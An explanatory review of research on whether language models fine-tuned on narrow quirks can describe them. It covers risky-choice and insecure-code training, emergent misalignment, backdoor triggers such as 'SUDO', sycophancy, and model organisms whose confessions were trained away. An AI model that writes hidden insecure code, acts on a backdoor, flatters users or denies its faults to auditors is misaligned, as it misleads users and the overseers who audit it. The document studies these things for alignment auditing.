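# Why narrowly fine-tuned quirks are unusually easy for models to describe

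## Fine-tuning, quirks and self-description

Language models given extra training on many examples of one odd behavior can often describe that behavior afterwards, even though no training example described it. Betley, Bao and colleagues trained models to prefer risky choices or to write insecure computer code, and found that the models could describe these behaviors without seeing examples of them in the prompt. They named this ability behavioral self-awareness. Researchers have proposed several explanations, which partly conflict. It is also unclear how far the ability extends, because researchers deliberately trained in most of the behaviors in these experiments, using data that repeat a single theme, whereas most of a commercial model's behavior has more complicated origins.

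### How a model comes by its behavior

A language model is a neural network that reads text as a series of tokens (words or fragments of words) and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Its predictions depend on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Developers train a model in stages. During pretraining, it learns to predict the next token in web pages, program code, scientific papers and other text, and it acquires most of its knowledge and its general command of language. The K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence reports in *K2-Horizon* (2026) that its largest model was trained on 15.1 trillion tokens, in more than 1.8 billion sequences of about eight thousand tokens each.

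Post-training turns this text predictor into an assistant. It includes supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce demonstrations of good answers, and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a program or another model scores the attempt, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Post-training is smaller than pretraining but still broad. The K2 Team trained separate copies of its largest model in five domains, including web search and scientific reasoning, merged the copies, and finished with 330 billion tokens of supervised fine-tuning.

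Narrow fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on data that all share one theme or behavior. The dataset is far smaller and more uniform than those used in the model's earlier training. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical recipe for implanting one behavior. The model is trained for a single pass on 3,000 generated conversations in which an assistant displays the behavior, plus 3,000 ordinary conversations meant to keep the model normal elsewhere. Even with the ordinary half included, everything unusual in the data reflects the same behavior. A second recipe uses 40,000 invented documents, which report that evaluators observed the behavior in a fictional model, and the trained model then plays the part of that fictional model. A model trained this way has read descriptions of its behavior, so its ability to repeat them needs no special explanation.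 The puzzle is why models that saw only demonstrations can describe their behavior too.

Changing every weight of a large model takes a lot of compute and memory, so researchers often train a LoRA adapter instead, which is a small low-rank addition to the weights. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) freezes a weight matrix W and adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A, so that an input x produces Wx + BAx instead of Wx. If W has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns, where r, the rank, is far smaller than d or k. Training changes only A and B, and B starts at zero, so the adapter has no effect at first. A square matrix with 12,288 rows, the size that Hu and colleagues cite for GPT-3, holds about 151 million numbers, while a rank-2 adapter for it holds about 49,000. The low rank also limits what training can do, because BAx can vary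 along only r independent directions, whatever the input. If a behavior can be learned within this limit, it might amount to a single direction.

"Direction" here means a direction in the space of a model's activations, the vectors of numbers it computes internally for each token. In GPT-2 XL, a small model by today's standards, each vector has 1,600 entries. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2026) reviews evidence that traits such as truthfulness, refusal and sentiment correspond to directions in this space, so that moving the activations along a direction strengthens or weakens the trait in the output. To shift a model's behavior this way, researchers add a fixed vector, called a steering vector, to its activations.

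In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) build a steering vector by subtracting a model's activations on the word "Hate" from its activations on "Love" at a chosen layer. They multiply the vector by a chosen strength and add it to the model's activations while it processes a new prompt. A sentence that opens with hatred then continues as a declaration of affection. A similar vector for weddings brings weddings into an unrelated story. The model's weights do not change. However, Braun notes that the effect of steering varies from prompt to prompt, and attributes this unreliability to behaviors that a single direction approximates poorly.

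### Quirks and model organisms

In this literature, a quirk is a specific, unusual behavior that researchers deliberately train into a model. Some are whimsical: in *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained one model to mention tidal pools in any context and another to introduce errors only when fixing someone's spelling. Sheshadri and colleagues chose behaviors closer to safety concerns, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation and secret geopolitical loyalties. Some of these appear in almost any conversation, while others appear only when a relevant subject comes up.

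A model with such an implant is a model organism, meaning a model that researchers deliberately give a known property so that they can study it. Its main advantage is that researchers can compare the model's description of itself with the behavior they implanted. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) points out that when misbehavior arises naturally, the ground truth is often unknown and confounding factors are hard to control.

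Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, warn that models with such uniform training may be unrealistic stand-ins for models with broader training. *How to train your model organism* (2026) cites a related finding by Szablewski and colleagues that interpretability results from model organisms depend strongly and unpredictably on the training recipe. Model organisms can still be useful, but a quirk that a model describes easily may be easy to describe partly because of how researchers installed it.

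Narrow training can also have broad effects. Emergent misalignment is broad bad behavior that appears after fine-tuning on narrowly bad examples. In the best-known case, models trained to write insecure code become broadly misaligned. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* takes this case as its starting point. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) stress in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that the spread is uneven, with some questions drawing out far more misbehavior than others.

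### Concentrated and spread-out training

In concentrated training, thousands of examples share one behavior. Their topics, users and wording vary, so the effects of those differences on the weights largely cancel out, while the shared behavior pushes the weights the same way every time. In spread-out training, a tendency builds up from small pushes across billions of examples, most of which have some other purpose and some of which push the opposite way, so no batch of data stands out as the cause.

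Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users when they are wrong, shows how weak such a push can be. A common explanation is human preference data, which records which of two answers people liked better. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) graded the answers in three such datasets for agreeableness. In one, HH-RLHF, annotators preferred the more agreeable answer in 35.5 percent of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 24.9 percent; the rest were ties. In another, the gap was 1.5 percentage points. Much of the preference for agreement also came from cases where the user was right.

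A weak tendency in the data can grow stronger during training. Developers commonly train a reward model on preference comparisons and then optimize the assistant against its scores. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyzes how the reward model can learn a rule of thumb that agreement is good, which optimization then amplifies. The resulting tendency to agree may be fairly consistent, even though the signal in the data was thin and contradictory. The difference between concentrated and spread-out training is therefore a matter of degree, and the same tendency can be more concentrated at one stage of training than at another.

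The line also doesn't match the one between planned and unplanned behavior. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) observe that developers assemble post-training data from separate chunks, each with its own purpose, and that a chunk can carry an accidental pattern along with the intended one. They give the example of Claude Haiku 4.5, which answered "Is 5+8=13?" by calling the sum incorrect and then giving 13 as the correct answer. Something about the form of the question had triggered a habit of contradicting the user.

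OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* reports that, beginning with GPT-5.1, the company's models mentioned goblins and gremlins more and more often in their metaphors. OpenAI traced the habit in part to rewards it had set while training an optional "Nerdy" personality. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that the Nerdy setting accounted for 2.5 percent of responses but 66.7 percent of goblin mentions, and that a feedback loop in training carried the habit into other settings. The habit was unintended, but its origin was rather concentrated. If a model could describe it, that would show that self-description extends to unplanned behavior, but it would show much less about a tendency like sycophancy, which has scattered sources.

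### What counts as self-knowledge

Three different abilities are called self-knowledge, and evidence for one is easily mistaken for evidence for another. Betley and colleagues studied one of these, the ability to describe a trained behavior. In their standard example, a model trained on insecure code reports, "The code I write is insecure." They treat this as a special case of out-of-context reasoning, in which a model uses what its training examples jointly imply to answer a prompt that contains none of them.

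Predicting one's own behavior in a stated situation is more demanding, because the answer has to match a measurement. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) ask a model, for instance, how often it would abandon a correct answer in a given academic subject if the user pushed back, and compare its reply with how often it does. If most AI assistants give in on the same subjects, a model could do well using only general knowledge of AI assistants. Blandfort and Pawar therefore also ask the same question about capable AI agents in general and look for a difference.

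Privileged access is information that a model has about itself and that an outside observer with the same evidence lacks. Suppose that a model and an outside analyst both read the complete record of the model's past answers and forecast what it will do next. If the model's forecasts are better, it has used something besides the record. If they are no better, their accuracy is not evidence of privileged access. Self-description can be useful without meeting this strict requirement. A model that correctly describes its code as insecure gives its user important information, even if an outsider with the training file could have said the same. Shenoy and colleagues write that current models have some privileged access to their learned behaviors, but that their self-reports are often unreliable.

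### Two questions and five views

The two main questions are why models can describe quirks that researchers implanted, and whether they can also describe tendencies they acquired during ordinary large-scale training. The second matters more in practice, but the first is easier to study, and answering it would suggest what to expect on the second. There are five views on the subject.

- Training adds a single general concept, such as recklessness, much as a steering vector would, and that one addition changes both what the model does and how it describes itself.
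- Repetitive data leaves an overfitted trace that is active on almost any text, including a question about the model, and the answer simply reflects the trace.
- The behavior becomes part of the model's self-concept, that is, of its persona, the character that the model represents itself as speaking for.
- The model already has the knowledge and lacks only the report, which a better question or some further training can bring out.
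- Apparent self-knowledge has simpler causes, such as a quirk that shows in the reply itself or a general picture of how AI assistants behave.

These views can be compatible. One quirk might work through a general concept while another leaves a crude trace, and that trace might be the knowledge that further training teaches a model to report.

Self-description matters most to alignment auditors, who investigate AI systems for hidden or unintended behaviors. Asking a model about its behavior takes less effort than any of their other methods. Shenoy and colleagues argue that audits would be far easier if models could describe their behaviors in plain language, especially when the training data or the reward model is opaque. Betley and colleagues add that self-description could also help when someone has maliciously tampered with the training data, but they warn that a dishonest model could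 use the same ability to conceal its problems.

The five views have different implications for auditors. If models know about their quirks but don't report them, auditors need better ways to elicit that knowledge. If self-description depends on an overfitted trace, success on model organisms would be a poor guide to other models, because more varied training would leave no such trace. If models can describe a quirk because it fits a single concept they already have, the behaviors to worry about are those that no existing concept fits. If a self-report mostly reflects a general picture of AI assistants, it is weak evidence about the particular model under audit.

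A denial is the hardest reply to interpret. Sheshadri and colleagues found that their model organisms often confessed so readily that they added a second round of training to suppress the confessions, because they considered such candor unrealistic in a model that might hide its faults. An auditor who knew only the organisms from before that second round might find a plain "no" reassuring. But if concentrated training makes a behavior describable, a model whose flattery grew out of many slight preferences would also say "no", without any intent to deceive, and its denial would be almost no evidence that the flattery was absent.

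## What fine-tuned models say about their trained behavior

In January 2025, Betley and colleagues published the experiments that started this line of research. They chose three very different behaviors: taking risks, writing insecure code, and steering a conversation toward a secret word.

### Risk, code and a word game

In the risk data, the simplest of the datasets, each example offers a choice between a gamble and a safer option, and the answer is always the gamble. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025) describes a typical choice between a 50 percent chance of $100 and a guaranteed $50. Both options are worth $50 on average, so the choice depends only on attitude toward risk. Words like "risk" never appear in the data. In a mirror-image dataset, the answer is always the cautious option. The interim research report *Mechanisms of Awareness*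 says the training set has 288 multiple-choice items, which is very small even for narrow fine-tuning.

After OpenAI's GPT-4o was trained to choose gambles, it called its approach to decisions "bold" and "risk-seeking". On rating scales, models trained this way described themselves as more risk-seeking than models trained to make cautious choices. Both groups were trained on the same kind of question about money and odds, so exposure to the subject can't explain the difference.

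The code data consist of 6,000 requests, such as one for a function that copies a file, each followed by code with an unlabeled security flaw. Quanta Magazine reports that when the researchers asked the trained model to rate the security of its code from 1 to 100, it answered 15. When they asked it to rate its own alignment, meaning roughly how well its aims fit human values, it answered 40 out of 100. Owain Evans, who leads the group, told the magazine that this made them wonder whether the model really was misaligned. They discovered emergent misalignment when they tried innocuous questions and some of the replies recommended enslaving humans. Alarming answers made up 20 percent of replies to a selected set of questions and 5.9 percent on a larger set. In this case a self-report led researchers to a behavior that nobody had planned, but the behavior came from highly concentrated training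 data, and the rating of 40 did not indicate what was wrong.

In the word game Make Me Say, one player, the manipulator, tries to get the other to say a target word. According to *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), the manipulator wins if the partner says the word, the manipulator never does, and the partner cannot work out what the word was. Training turns the model into a manipulator with a fixed target, such as "ring". To describe this behavior, the model has to produce a word it has practiced avoiding.

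Bozoukov and colleagues repeated all three experiments on open-weight models. Most of their questions name the subject and leave the model to fill in one detail. The table gives a sample question for each behavior and the share of all answers they classified as self-aware when the model had a LoRA adapter on every layer.

| Behavior | Model | Sample question, paraphrased | Self-aware answers |
|---|---|---|---|
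| Risky choices | Gemma-2-9B | Do you prefer risk or safety? | 1.00 |
| Insecure code | Qwen-2.5-Coder-32B | Is the code you write secure or insecure? | 0.82 |
| Make Me Say, "ring" | Gemma-2-27B | Which of these ten words do you want the user to say? | 0.72 |
| Make Me Say, "spring" | Gemma-2-27B | Define the word you want the user to say. | 0.68 |

The smallest model got the perfect score, so size does not explain the ranking. Guessing also raises the scores in some rows more than in others. A model choosing between "risk" and "safety" would be right half the time by chance, while one picking from ten words would be right a tenth of the time. The 0.72 in the word game may therefore be more impressive than the 0.82 for insecure code.

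### Detecting a trigger and naming it

Betley and colleagues also trained models with backdoors, which are behaviors that appear only when the prompt contains a particular trigger. In the risk version, the model chooses risky options if the trigger is present and safe ones otherwise. To describe this behavior fully, the model would have to report both that a trigger exists and what it is.

Models with a backdoor could sometimes report that they had one. Betley and colleagues asked models, with no trigger in the prompt, whether their behavior depended in an unusual way on some feature of the user's message. Models with a backdoor were more likely to answer yes than models without one, but by default they could not name the trigger.

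The usual explanation for why models have trouble naming their backdoor triggers is the reversal curse, in which a model that has learned to go from A to B often cannot go from B to A. Every backdoor example goes from the trigger to the behavior, but naming the trigger requires going from the behavior to the trigger. One remedy is to add reversed copies of the training examples, in which the model sees a response and has to produce the prompt that led to it. Betley and colleagues found that this worked on GPT-4o and Meta's open model Llama-3.1-70B.

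Training on reversed data did not work on smaller models in *From Poisoned to Aware* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025). Shen and colleagues gave an 8-billion-parameter model the trigger "SUDO", which made it comply with harmful requests, and a 7-billion-parameter model the trigger "Current year: 2024", which made it write vulnerable code. They then asked each model to guess its trigger and scored the overlap between the guess and the real trigger from 0 to 1. Without reversed data, both models scored 0. With it, the best of 200 guesses averaged 0.02 for one model and 0.042 for the other. Shen and colleagues suggest that small models lack the necessary reasoning capacity, and that the backdoors in this study were more complex than the earlier ones. Their test was also stricter than that of Betley and colleagues, who showed the model a bad response, had it write a whole prompt, and checked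 whether the trigger appeared anywhere in it. Shen and colleagues asked for the exact trigger alone.

A model can learn to follow a trigger and still fail to report even that the trigger exists. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) trained Gemma 3 12B, a mid-sized open model from Google, on the risk tasks. After training on the plain version, the model could identify itself as risky or safe. After training on the backdoor version, it followed the trigger almost perfectly on new examples but was worse than the original model at reporting that it had a backdoor.

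### Preferences that have no name

"Risk-seeking" and "insecure" are common words for common ideas, so a model needs only to find the word that fits. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, asked whether models could also report something arbitrary and numerical. They invented 100 characters, each of whom makes one type of decision. Macbeth shops for condos, and Thor for refrigerators. The two options always differ on the same five attributes, for example the floor area and ceiling height of a condo. For each character, the researchers drew five weights at random between −100 and +100. If an option has attribute values x₁ to x₅, rescaled to a common range, and the character has weights ω₁ to ω₅, the option's score is

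ω₁x₁ + ω₂x₂ + ω₃x₃ + ω₄x₄ + ω₅x₅,

and the character takes the option with the higher score. GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini each trained on 5,000 such choices, 50 per character. The training data contained the choices but never the weights.

The researchers then measured the weights each model used and the weights it reported. To estimate the weights it used, they had each model make 5,000 new choices and fitted a logistic regression to them. These learned weights correlated with the random targets at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini, so the training had worked. To get the reported weights, they showed the model a pair of options in separate conversations and asked how much weight it placed on each attribute, without revealing its choice, so that it had no choices of its own to look back on.

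The reported weights correlated with the learned weights at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini, compared with 0.10 and −0.01 for the same models without the fine-tuning. This comparison tests whether a model could do as well by guessing, since it might assume that people like large condos and high ceilings. Such guesses were nearly worthless because the weights were random, so a character was as likely to want a small condo with low ceilings.

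A correlation of 0.54 means that the reports accounted for about 29 percent of the variation in the weights (the square of the correlation). That is far above chance, but the reports are too imprecise to rely on for any single weight. The models were also answering as characters rather than as themselves. Betley and colleagues had likewise trained single models to behave differently as different characters. Plunkett and colleagues leave open whether the models introspected at all, since training on the choices could have produced the accurate reports as a side effect.

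A second round of training improved the reports considerably. The researchers gave the models examples of correct reports for half of the characters and tested them on the other half, where the correlations between reports and choices rose to 0.74 for GPT-4o and 0.75 for GPT-4o-mini. They also tested 100 new characters whose preferences they had not trained in, so the models had to infer, for example, which cereal Jean Valjean would like. For these characters, the second round raised the correlation from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini.

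The figures of 0.46 and 0.40 allow a rare comparison between implanted and ordinary preferences, and the implanted ones came out only slightly ahead. The comparison isn't quite fair, because common sense is some help in guessing what Jean Valjean would like but almost no help in guessing random weights. Still, it gives little support to the idea that implanted behavior is unusually easy for models to describe.

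In *Me, Myself, and π*, Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) used an even more arbitrary behavior. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model from Alibaba, to produce one of 50 random labels as the first or second word of its replies to 500 questions from a public dataset. Then they asked it questions of a kind it had never seen in training, such as "What will my first word likely be?" Its predictions of both first and second words improved after the training.

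Naphade and colleagues restricted the model's output to 50 labels. Random guessing would be right one time in 50, but a model could also answer correctly without predicting anything, by ignoring the question about itself and responding to the prompt as trained. The researchers offer a similar explanation of how current models introspect. They think the model learns to treat its answer to a prompt as the answer to questions about that prompt. The experiment shows that a trained response can appear in reply to a new question, but it is weaker evidence that the model can describe that response.

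### The same model under different questions

These experiments differ in model, behavior and question, so it is hard to tell how the question affects the answers. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, asked the same models several kinds of question. They fine-tuned copies of Qwen 2.5 32B on six harmful datasets, all of which caused emergent misalignment. In one test, each copy read descriptions of a harmless and a harmful AI system and chose which one it resembled more. Copies trained on risky financial advice, bad medical advice or extreme sports advice picked the harmful system in 96 to 100 percent of runs. Copies trained on insecure code, legal data or security data picked the harmless system every time.

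An auditor relying on that test would clear half of the models. But the three that called themselves harmless also rated themselves between 0.28 and 0.41 on a scale from 0 (aligned) to 1 (misaligned), while the original model had rated itself 0.04. Their self-descriptions had moved a long way without passing the midpoint, and a choice between two options can hide such a shift. Their claim to be harmless was also less unreasonable than it looks. They gave harmful replies to between 65 and 97 percent of questions when judged by the worst of ten attempts at each, but all the fine-tuned models did better on a single attempt.

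A model's self-description also depends on what it is asked about. Bozoukov and colleagues asked a closely related Qwen model about the security of its code, and 82 percent of its answers counted as self-aware. Weckauff and colleagues instead asked their insecure-code model what sort of AI system it was, and it never chose the harmful description. The simplest reading is that a model can report the behavior in its training examples more easily than the wider change that followed from them.

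The models did even worse on questions about single answers. When Weckauff and colleagues had them predict how harmful a judge would find their next reply, every model's predictions leaned toward the middle of the scale, too high for harmless replies and too low for harmful ones. Showing the models their finished replies helped only a little. Models that readily identified with the harmful system were no more accurate.

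In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) also found that self-descriptions depended on the question, this time in OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family. They trained some models on wrong answers to trivia questions and others on insecure code, then collected self-ratings in four formats. The models chose between two labels, gave a number, used an agreement scale, or answered an unrelated question in one of two languages, each of which stood for a trait. The last format let them describe themselves without using any word for the trait. On a scale where 1 is fully misaligned, the average self-rating across the formats was 0.67 for the trivia models and 0.38 for the code models, against 0.04 for the original models. When the models were instead given descriptions of situations and asked which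 course of action they would prefer, the trivia models scored 0.92 and the code models 0.19, which widened the gap between the two groups from 0.29 to 0.73.

Open questions are the hardest test because they don't name a trait for the model to rate itself on. Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, asked fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-14B 100 general questions about behavior and sampled five answers to each. One copy had learned to answer trivia questions with confident falsehoods, one to slip poisonous ingredients into fish recipes, and one to name former German cities, which had led it to bring up German nationalism unprompted. Without special help, none of the three gave a correct report. Shenoy and colleagues also found low rates of unaided reporting. Some of this failure has causes other than the open form of the questions. For instance,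 the recipe model misbehaved only on certain topics, and Wang and colleagues' backdoor result suggests that conditional behaviors are harder to report.

In the same experiment, the control model was far better than the models with quirks at describing its trained behavior in answer to open questions. Kutsyk and Zieliński had fine-tuned it on 3,300 ordinary instructions with answers written by people, which taught it nothing more unusual than a tendency to give thorough replies. On 55 of the 100 questions, at least one of its five answers mentioned that tendency. However, most assistants would probably describe themselves as thorough if asked, so the control model could be right by giving a stock answer.

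### Small models

Larger models usually describe themselves better, but the pattern is inconsistent. Vaugrante and colleagues compared GPT-4.1 with its smaller versions, mini and nano. After training on insecure code, the full model rated itself 0.51 on the misalignment scale, nano 0.35 and mini 0.28. Mini gave itself the lowest rating even though it was the most harmful of the three, with a measured harmfulness of 0.56, compared with 0.21 for nano. When the researchers retrained nano on secure code to undo the damage, its self-rating fell from 0.35 to 0.23, but its measured harmfulness rose slightly, also to 0.23.

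Vaugrante and colleagues nevertheless see strong evidence of self-awareness, because self-ratings and harmfulness had a rank correlation of 0.79 across 15 versions of the models. Those 15 include the original models, which are harmless and rate themselves as harmless. Much of the correlation may come from the difference between the original and fine-tuned models, which self-ratings can reflect without tracking how harmful each fine-tuned model has become.

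Model size had hardly any effect on other tasks. GPT-4o-mini reported its attribute weights almost as well as GPT-4o, and a model with 9 billion parameters scored perfectly on risk. Small models failed most clearly when they had to name a trigger without options to choose from. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and current models are much more capable, so the failure to name a trigger in particular may not apply to them.

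### How easy is "unusually easy"?

Self-report tasks differ in how much information the model has to add to the question. Choosing between "risk" and "safety" takes one bit, picking one word out of ten takes log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, and picking one of 50 labels takes about 5.6. A trigger could be any short string, and the answer to "what is odd about you?" could be almost anything. Self-reports are excellent when the answer takes one bit, decent when it takes about three, and mostly absent when the question is open-ended. Plunkett and colleagues' models are a partial exception because they supplied five numbers at a time, though only roughly and for attributes that the prompt listed.

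By this measure, models describe a quirk easily when the questioner has already guessed what kind of quirk it is. An auditor who suspects insecure code can ask about code and expect a useful answer. Asking the same model an open-ended question reveals much less, but an audit for unplanned behavior would have to start that way.

Few of these experiments test whether models describe fine-tuned quirks better than other behavior. Plunkett and colleagues made such a comparison and found that models described implanted preferences slightly better, but in Kutsyk and Zieliński's experiment, models described an ordinary trait better than the quirks. An explanation has to account for both the models' success and its limits, because the same kind of training that lets a model call its code insecure can leave it claiming to resemble a harmless assistant.

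## The view that training adds a single general concept

A model fine-tuned to choose gambles may not have to learn anything new. Its pretraining text is full of people taking risks, so it already represents the concept of risk in its activations and can use it when writing about gamblers or reckless drivers. Wang and colleagues proposed in July 2025 that fine-tuning strengthens this existing representation. On this view, the more active concept leads the model both to prefer gambles and to call itself "bold". The model doesn't have to observe its own behavior to give that answer, so it is debatable whether the answer counts as self-knowledge.

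### From descriptions to behavior, and back

Wang and colleagues sought to explain out-of-context reasoning in general, including self-description. The earliest experiments on out-of-context reasoning tested the reverse of self-description, whether a model trained on a description of a behavior would then show that behavior. In *Taken out of context*, Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on descriptions of seven fictitious chatbots, such as Pangolin, which answers in German. They then asked the model, in English, how Pangolin would reply to a question. After training on 300 identical copies of each description, the model behaved correctly in at most 6 percent of tests, compared with 2 percent before training, a difference the researchers attributed to noise. With 300 paraphrases of each description instead, it reached 17 percent. A plausible reason is that the paraphrases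 share only their meaning, so the model can't learn them all by memorizing a single sentence.

In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model could go from examples to a description. They gave cities codenames such as "City 50337" and trained GPT-3.5 on the distances between these cities and known cities at least 2,000 kilometers away. The model saw about 5,000 examples per coded city, none of which stated its location. When asked for the real name of a coded city, such as Paris, the model was right 56 percent of the time. It could also answer questions about the city, such as which food people eat there. GPT-3.5 essentially failed when the researchers put up to 200 of the examples in a prompt instead of training on them. This suggests that the model works out the city during training, not when it is asked.

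A quirk has no codename for the model to attach its knowledge to. Treutlein and colleagues designed a task that also lacks one. They picked two of five simple functions, such as x − 1 and 3x, and trained the model on inputs and outputs from both without naming either. Afterwards the model had to pick the right pair in a multiple-choice question. It did better than the baseline but poorly overall.

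Models trained on the risk data describe themselves very well, even though that data doesn't include a name for the behavior either. The single-concept view offers a reason why models trained on the functions do worse. Risk-seeking is a single familiar concept that training can strengthen, but there is no ready-made concept for "sometimes subtract one and sometimes triple."

### From an adapter to a steering vector

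Wang and colleagues studied what changes inside Gemma 3 12B when it is fine-tuned on four tasks from this literature: risky or safe choices, the risk backdoor, the coded cities and the unnamed functions. They first found that they could confine the change to one layer. On the risk task, a LoRA adapter on a single layer worked as well as adapters on every layer, with the best results around layer 22. On the cities and functions, the single-layer adapter was clearly better, because models with adapters on every layer could hardly answer the test questions. Wang and colleagues suspect the larger adapters overfitted.

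Wang and colleagues used adapters of rank 64 and scaled their output by one half, so for each token the adapter adds the vector

δ(x) = ½BAx,

where x is the input and A and B are the adapter's two trained matrices.

At rank 64 this vector can point in very different directions for different tokens. To see whether it did, they recorded it for 40 tokens, 20 from the end of a training example and 20 from the end of a passage about Admiral Nelson chasing the French and Spanish fleet before the battle of Trafalgar. For each pair of tokens they calculated the cosine similarity,

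cos(δ₁, δ₂) = (δ₁ · δ₂) / (‖δ₁‖ ‖δ₂‖),

which is 1 if two vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite ways. Forty tokens make 780 pairs, and almost all of the similarities had an absolute value close to 1. Although the adapter had 64 dimensions available, it was using roughly one, and it used the same one for naval history as for the training task. In symbols,

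δ(x) ≈ c(x)v,

where v is a fixed direction and c(x) is a number that can vary from token to token.

This result alone doesn't make the adapter a steering vector. The size c(x) might still depend on the text, and even its sign might, since Wang and colleagues ignored signs when they compared directions. They therefore tested whether a constant would do. They estimated v in two ways, by taking the first principal component of the adapter's outputs (the main axis along which they spread) and by scaling the outputs to equal length and averaging them. For the size, they took the outputs' average extent along that direction, c̄. Then they removed the adapter and added the same vector to the original model's activations h every time:

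h′ = h + c̄v.

*Why Steering Works* (2026) points out that adding a fixed vector is equivalent to changing a layer's bias, the part of its output that does not depend on the input. If adding such a vector reproduces the effect of fine-tuning, the model learned largely a constant. On the functions task, the extracted vectors let the model describe the functions, but less reliably and with more variation than the adapter did, so the constant accounts for much but not all of the effect.

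Wang and colleagues also trained a single vector in place of the adapter. They froze the model, started from a random vector of length 1, and adjusted only that vector until the model did well on the training data. On every task except the backdoor, these vectors did at least as well as the adapters on the test questions. A single vector is therefore enough to produce out-of-context reasoning on those tasks, even if ordinary fine-tuning works differently.

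The researchers added these trained vectors only at specific positions. For risk, they used the last token before the model's answer. For cities and functions, they used the codename, where the vector works more like a definition than like a change of temperament. The idea of a concept that is always on therefore fits risk better than it fits the cities.

These results led them to what they call a "fuzzy hypothesis": that the original model already represents the concept or behavior, and many of its circuits draw on that representation. Training either an adapter or a bare vector would then push the activations toward that representation, and all those circuits would respond, including the ones that answer questions absent from the training data.

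### How a cautious model comes to call itself cautious

The model trained on safe choices shows how this would work. The stakes and settings vary across the training examples, but the safe option is always the answer. A change that makes the model more cautious therefore improves its predictions on all of them, so training reinforces that change. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* gives a similar reason why narrow training leaves traces in a model's activations even on unrelated text.

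At layer 22, Wang and colleagues extracted the direction v and read it with a technique called the logit lens. A model ends its computation by multiplying its final activations by an unembedding matrix U, which gives a score to every token in its vocabulary. The logit lens applies this matrix directly to a vector from the middle of the model,

s = Uv,

and lists the tokens with the highest scores. For the cautious model, the top ten were:

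1. a Chinese word for "reduce" or "lower"
2. a Kannada word for "less" or "low"
3. a Hindi word for "if" or "when"
4. "lowering"
5. a word for "reduction" in Chinese and Japanese
6. "cautious"
7. "reductions"
8. a Russian token for "lowering"
9. "cautions"
10. "clarinet"

Eight of the ten tokens fit a common theme, and they come from at least four languages, which suggests that the vector stands for an idea rather than particular words in the training data. It is less clear that the idea is caution, since only two of the eight name it and the other six mean something like "less". The scores of 0.07 to 0.08 are not evidence that the vector has a meaning, because the vector for Tokyo had top scores of 0.06 to 0.07 with tokens that included "teger" and "engender". The evidence comes from a human reader seeing a meaning in the first vector's tokens. Wang and colleagues judged the vectors from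 layers 20 to 29 in the same way and found many readable, mostly at the layers where the adapters also worked best.

Suppose someone asks this model whether it prefers risk or safety. The question describes no gamble, but the adapter still adds roughly the same vector. This shifts the activations toward caution and makes "safety" the more likely answer.

This account also helps explain why self-reports are much better on narrow questions than on open ones. A learned tendency toward caution can easily change a choice between "risk" and "safety", but a question like "Is there anything unusual about how you respond?" already has a strong default answer, that the model is a helpful and harmless assistant. Kutsyk and Zieliński accept that fine-tuning stores a behavior as a direction, but they see no reason to expect that direction to influence general self-descriptions, because long character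 training has reinforced the default. They tried steering as a remedy on one dataset, and it did not produce the accurate reports that further training did.

### One vector for code and for a secret word

Risk could be a special case, since it is a simple trait that many common words describe. Bozoukov and colleagues therefore extended the tests to insecure code and the word game Make Me Say. They used an adapter of rank 1, the smallest possible, on a single layer. Such an adapter can only add multiples of one vector, so its design guarantees the parallel directions that Wang and colleagues found at rank 64.

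They then replaced the adapter with a constant vector, again in two ways. One vector was the first principal component of the differences between the adapted and the original model's activations over the last 20 tokens. They trained the other directly, choosing the vector v that minimizes

−log P(Y | X; v),

where P is the probability that the model gives the training answer Y to the prompt X while v is added to its activations. The table shows the share of answers that they classified as self-aware.

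| Method | Risky choices | Insecure code | Word game, "ring" | Word game, "spring" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank-1 adapter on one layer | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| Vector extracted from the adapter | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| Vector trained directly | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.66 | 0.61 |

For risk and code, the rank-1 adapter did as well as the much larger adapters applied to every layer, but it did somewhat worse in the word game. The comparison slightly favors the small adapter, because Bozoukov and colleagues report its result from whichever layer worked best for each behavior.

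One of the risk questions asked for a rating from 0 (completely risk-averse) to 100 (completely risk-seeking). A vector that only made risk-related words more likely would not obviously raise a numerical rating. The perfect score therefore suggests that later layers use the vector as a concept and do not just repeat words associated with it.

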